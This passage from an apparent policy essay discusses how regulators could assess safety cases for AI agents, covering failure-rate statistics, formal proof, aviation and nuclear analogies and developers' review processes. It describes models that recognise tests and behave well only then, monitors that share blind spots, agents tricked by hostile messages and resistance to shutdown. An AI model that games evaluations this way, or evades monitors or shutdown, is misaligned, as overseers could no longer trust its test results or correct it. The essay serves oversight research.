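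The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which may be untrue. Suppose 1 task in 100 involves a message written to trick the agent. A realistic set of 30,000 trials then contains 300 such messages, and 300 successes show only that the agent falls for fewer than 1 in 100 of them. Criminals can send as many of these messages as they like, so the assessor should ask for a separate limit on the agent's failure rate against them. Running 30,000 small variations on 300 tasks may also provide little more evidence than 300 trials.

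A safety case also depends on how reliably failures are detected. If the software that scores the trials misses half of all failures, a clean record supports a limit of only 1 in 5,000, rather than 1 in 10,000. Testing many versions makes it more likely that one passes by chance. If a developer tests 20 versions of an agent, each with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, each version has a 5 percent chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is about 64 percent. Developers should therefore register their tests with the assessor beforehand and report every attempt.

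Short trials can miss failures that appear only in long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long-running work that failed, during limited internal use, in ways the company's tests had missed. Those tests would have looked like good evidence in a safety case. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before it restored limited access.

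### Models that recognize a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while a test was running. An AI model might do something similar without being programmed to, if it can tell a test from real work. If a model recognizes 80 percent of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, only 6,000 of 30,000 clean trials show anything about its behavior in use, and they support a failure-rate limit of 1 in 2,000. If it recognizes every test, the trials show nothing about its behavior in use.

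*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, summarizes OpenAI's training guidelines. They recommend that developers track how often models notice that they are being tested and set thresholds that block further progress. One way to detect this is to read the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers, so the guidelines say that the automated graders used in training should not see this reasoning. A model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning could learn to write it regardless of what it was about to do.

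A model may recognize a test without mentioning it. An assessor can make tests harder to spot by building them from records of real tasks, and can compare the results with how the agent behaves in use. If the agent fails more often with customers than in tests, the developer should have to weaken the claim in its safety case.

### The numbers in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation sets a much stricter limit. According to Levy and Perl, a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. Under the rule of three, proving this by testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

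The Future of Life Institute uses nuclear power as its model for Tier 2 but overstates the American safety standard. It writes that plants need a study showing that the annual risk of a meltdown is below one in a million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's usual benchmark for damage to a reactor's core is 1 in 10,000 a year, which is 100 times higher. One in a million is its guideline for a large release of radioactivity, which normally requires the containment to fail too. The commission treats both as goals, not legal limits, and most of today's plants were licensed before it adopted its safety goals in 1986. It would take more than 300 years without a meltdown at the 95 American reactors to demonstrate even the 1 in 10,000 rate.

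Both industries get their numbers mainly from analysis. Engineers know how often a pump or sensor fails, and they calculate how many parts would have to fail together. Suppose two flight computers each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if 1 percent of failures hit both computers at once, perhaps because they share a software bug, both will fail together about once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often.

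Developers often propose that one AI model should monitor another. If both come from the same training, they may miss the same problems, so an assessor can't multiply their failure rates to get the chance that both fail. Developers also have no list of a model's parts with a known failure rate for each. An assessor can calculate the risk for a shop agent's payment software, as engineers do for aircraft, but not for the model's judgment.

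### Certifying a failure rate by sampling

Levy and Perl propose a way to get numerical limits without such a list. A regulator first fixes the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which it must hold. A statistical tool then tests the system without looking inside it. For a network that recognizes pedestrians, the tool works as follows:

1. It takes a picture that the network classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, for instance with added glare.
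2. It records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy.
3. It checks whether those values follow a bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical adjustment.
4. It calculates from the curve how often the wrong answer would win.
5. It repeats this for many pictures, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

The method can estimate a failure rate before any failure has been observed because it extends the curve into the region where failures would occur, but the curve may fit badly at the extremes. Levy and Perl report that estimates for networks of 300 neurons came within 1 percent of exact calculations. In a test on a language model, the tool estimated 94.44 percent where the true figure was 94.61 percent. That is impressive for most purposes, but the gap is still more than a million times larger than one in a billion.

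The margin for sampling error is an even bigger obstacle. The paper uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula that lets a developer calculate the necessary sample in advance. For one in a billion at 99 percent confidence, the sample is about 2 × 10^18 pictures, which a computer checking a billion pictures a second would need about 70 years to process. For 1 in 10,000 at 95 percent confidence, the formula requires 150 million pictures, while the rule of three requires 30,000. The emergency braking example is an illustration, and according to the paper, a full validation on a real system still has to follow.

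The method fits language models even less well. When testers add typing errors to a sentence, the values often don't follow a bell curve, and the formal guarantee then fails. The method also doesn't cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the agreed range, and a general agent's work has no obvious range to agree on. The procedure around the tool is more useful for licensing than the tool itself. The authority would publish the acceptable failure rate before anyone tests the system, and a developer would have to repeat the test after any major update.

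### Formal proof

A mathematical proof avoids the problems of sampling because it covers every possible input. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the best-known case for using proofs in 2023. They expect AI will soon be good enough at mathematics to write programs together with proofs that the programs meet their specifications. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so people could use a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it. The institute argues on this basis that AI systems could write verifiable code to replace the neural networks that nobody can inspect.

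The shop agent's payment software is short enough that a programmer could already prove that it never approves more than $200 in a day, whatever the agent requests. The proof would hold even if the agent received hostile messages or its model recognized tests. Aguirre thinks that AI-powered proof software could later extend such proofs to much more complex programs, such as the "wrappers" that surround a model, and even to AI itself.

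Proving anything similar about the model is much harder. Levy and Perl write that the computation becomes unmanageable for networks of more than a few thousand neurons, and large language models are far larger. The institute proposes replacing the network with code, but nobody has shown that such code could do what a general agent does.

The deeper objection is that a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and somebody has to write into that specification what counts as harm. Anthropic, in its own sketches of safety cases, says that mathematically guaranteeing an AI system's real-world safety is "probably infeasible". A proof that an agent obeys the $200 limit, for example, doesn't stop it from spending $200 on something illegal, and the proof assumes that the bank's computers behave as the programmer expects.

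Levy and Perl cite a 2011 claim that no commercial airliner had crashed because of a failure in software certified under aviation's main standard. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after their flight-control software, misled by a faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The software did what its designers had specified, but the specification was wrong, so proving that the code matched it would not have prevented the crashes.

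The institute's Tier 3 also requires proof that a system will never resist being turned off. A specification could forbid an agent from altering the program that stops it. It would be much harder to define, in a form a computer can check, what counts as talking an operator out of turning it off.

### How developers and institutes use safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) says that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new behavior appears at each level of capability. Its guidelines don't cover release.

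Under OpenAI's proposed rules, several senior managers would review each safety case and any one of them could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time, the run would pause automatically. These rules are useful, but every reviewer works for the company that is waiting to release the product.

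OpenAI had made safety cases part of its process by November 18, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model needs a safety review to move from research to internal use and from there to customers. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the decisions, but no public authority has to approve them.

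Britain's government does not claim that role either. Anthropic takes its definition of a safety case from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. But in October the institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said that it aimed to help establish good practice that could later become formal standards, not to impose requirements on developers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan their own standards body by early 2027, thezvi reports.

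OpenAI went further on November 30. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that it wants developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. The first threshold would be whether they can reliably monitor a model's behavior. An assessor has a better chance of answering this narrower question than of determining whether a model is safe. Developers could plant known misbehavior in records of an agent's work and measure how much of it the monitors catch.

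On the same day, Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticized schemes that let a company release a model once auditors accept its safety case. He argues that such schemes act too late, because thieves can steal a company's discoveries before it releases anything. Requiring a license for training, with a security plan, would partly address this. His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He therefore expects assessors under commercial pressure to approve weak safety cases, and companies to carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". This is another reason to make refusal the default.

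### What an assessor can approve now

| Tier | What an assessor can approve | What nobody can show yet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A narrow tool, such as the protein-structure predictor, after an audit | That the auditors found every serious failure |
| 2 | Limits on frequent, visible failures in a stated setting | A reliable number for rare disasters |
| 3 | At most a small pilot of an agent whose possible losses software can cap | That a general agent will always accept shutdown, or that it shares human values |

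Tier 2 safety cases are the hardest to judge, because the law would require a limit on the risk of major harm. For an expert-level chat model, testers can count how often it answers questions about making a weapon. To estimate the yearly risk of an attack from that count, they would have to guess how many people will try and how many will succeed. The assessor should require the developer to state these guesses separately, not combine them into a single figure, so that others can challenge them.

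Most safe harbor claims are easier to judge, because they concern what a system is and not how likely it is to cause a disaster. If a developer calls its chat model passive, for example, an agency could apply the one-week test by hiring a few programmers to try the conversion. The exception is a claim that a system's expected harm is negligible, which raises all the difficulties of Tier 2.

For Tier 3, a pilot could supply evidence that laboratory tests can't. Suppose the authority lets the developer put the shop's agent in 100 shops for 30 days. With the weekly confirmation in place, the agent could lose at most $140,000 of the shops' money before their owners had to step in. It would also complete 150,000 real tasks, and if there were no failures, the developer could claim a failure rate below 1 in 50,000 for similar shops. The authority could then allow 1,000 shops. But there is no such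 limit on the damage that an agent with open internet access and the ability to run code could do in the first month, and on present evidence an assessor should refuse it a license.
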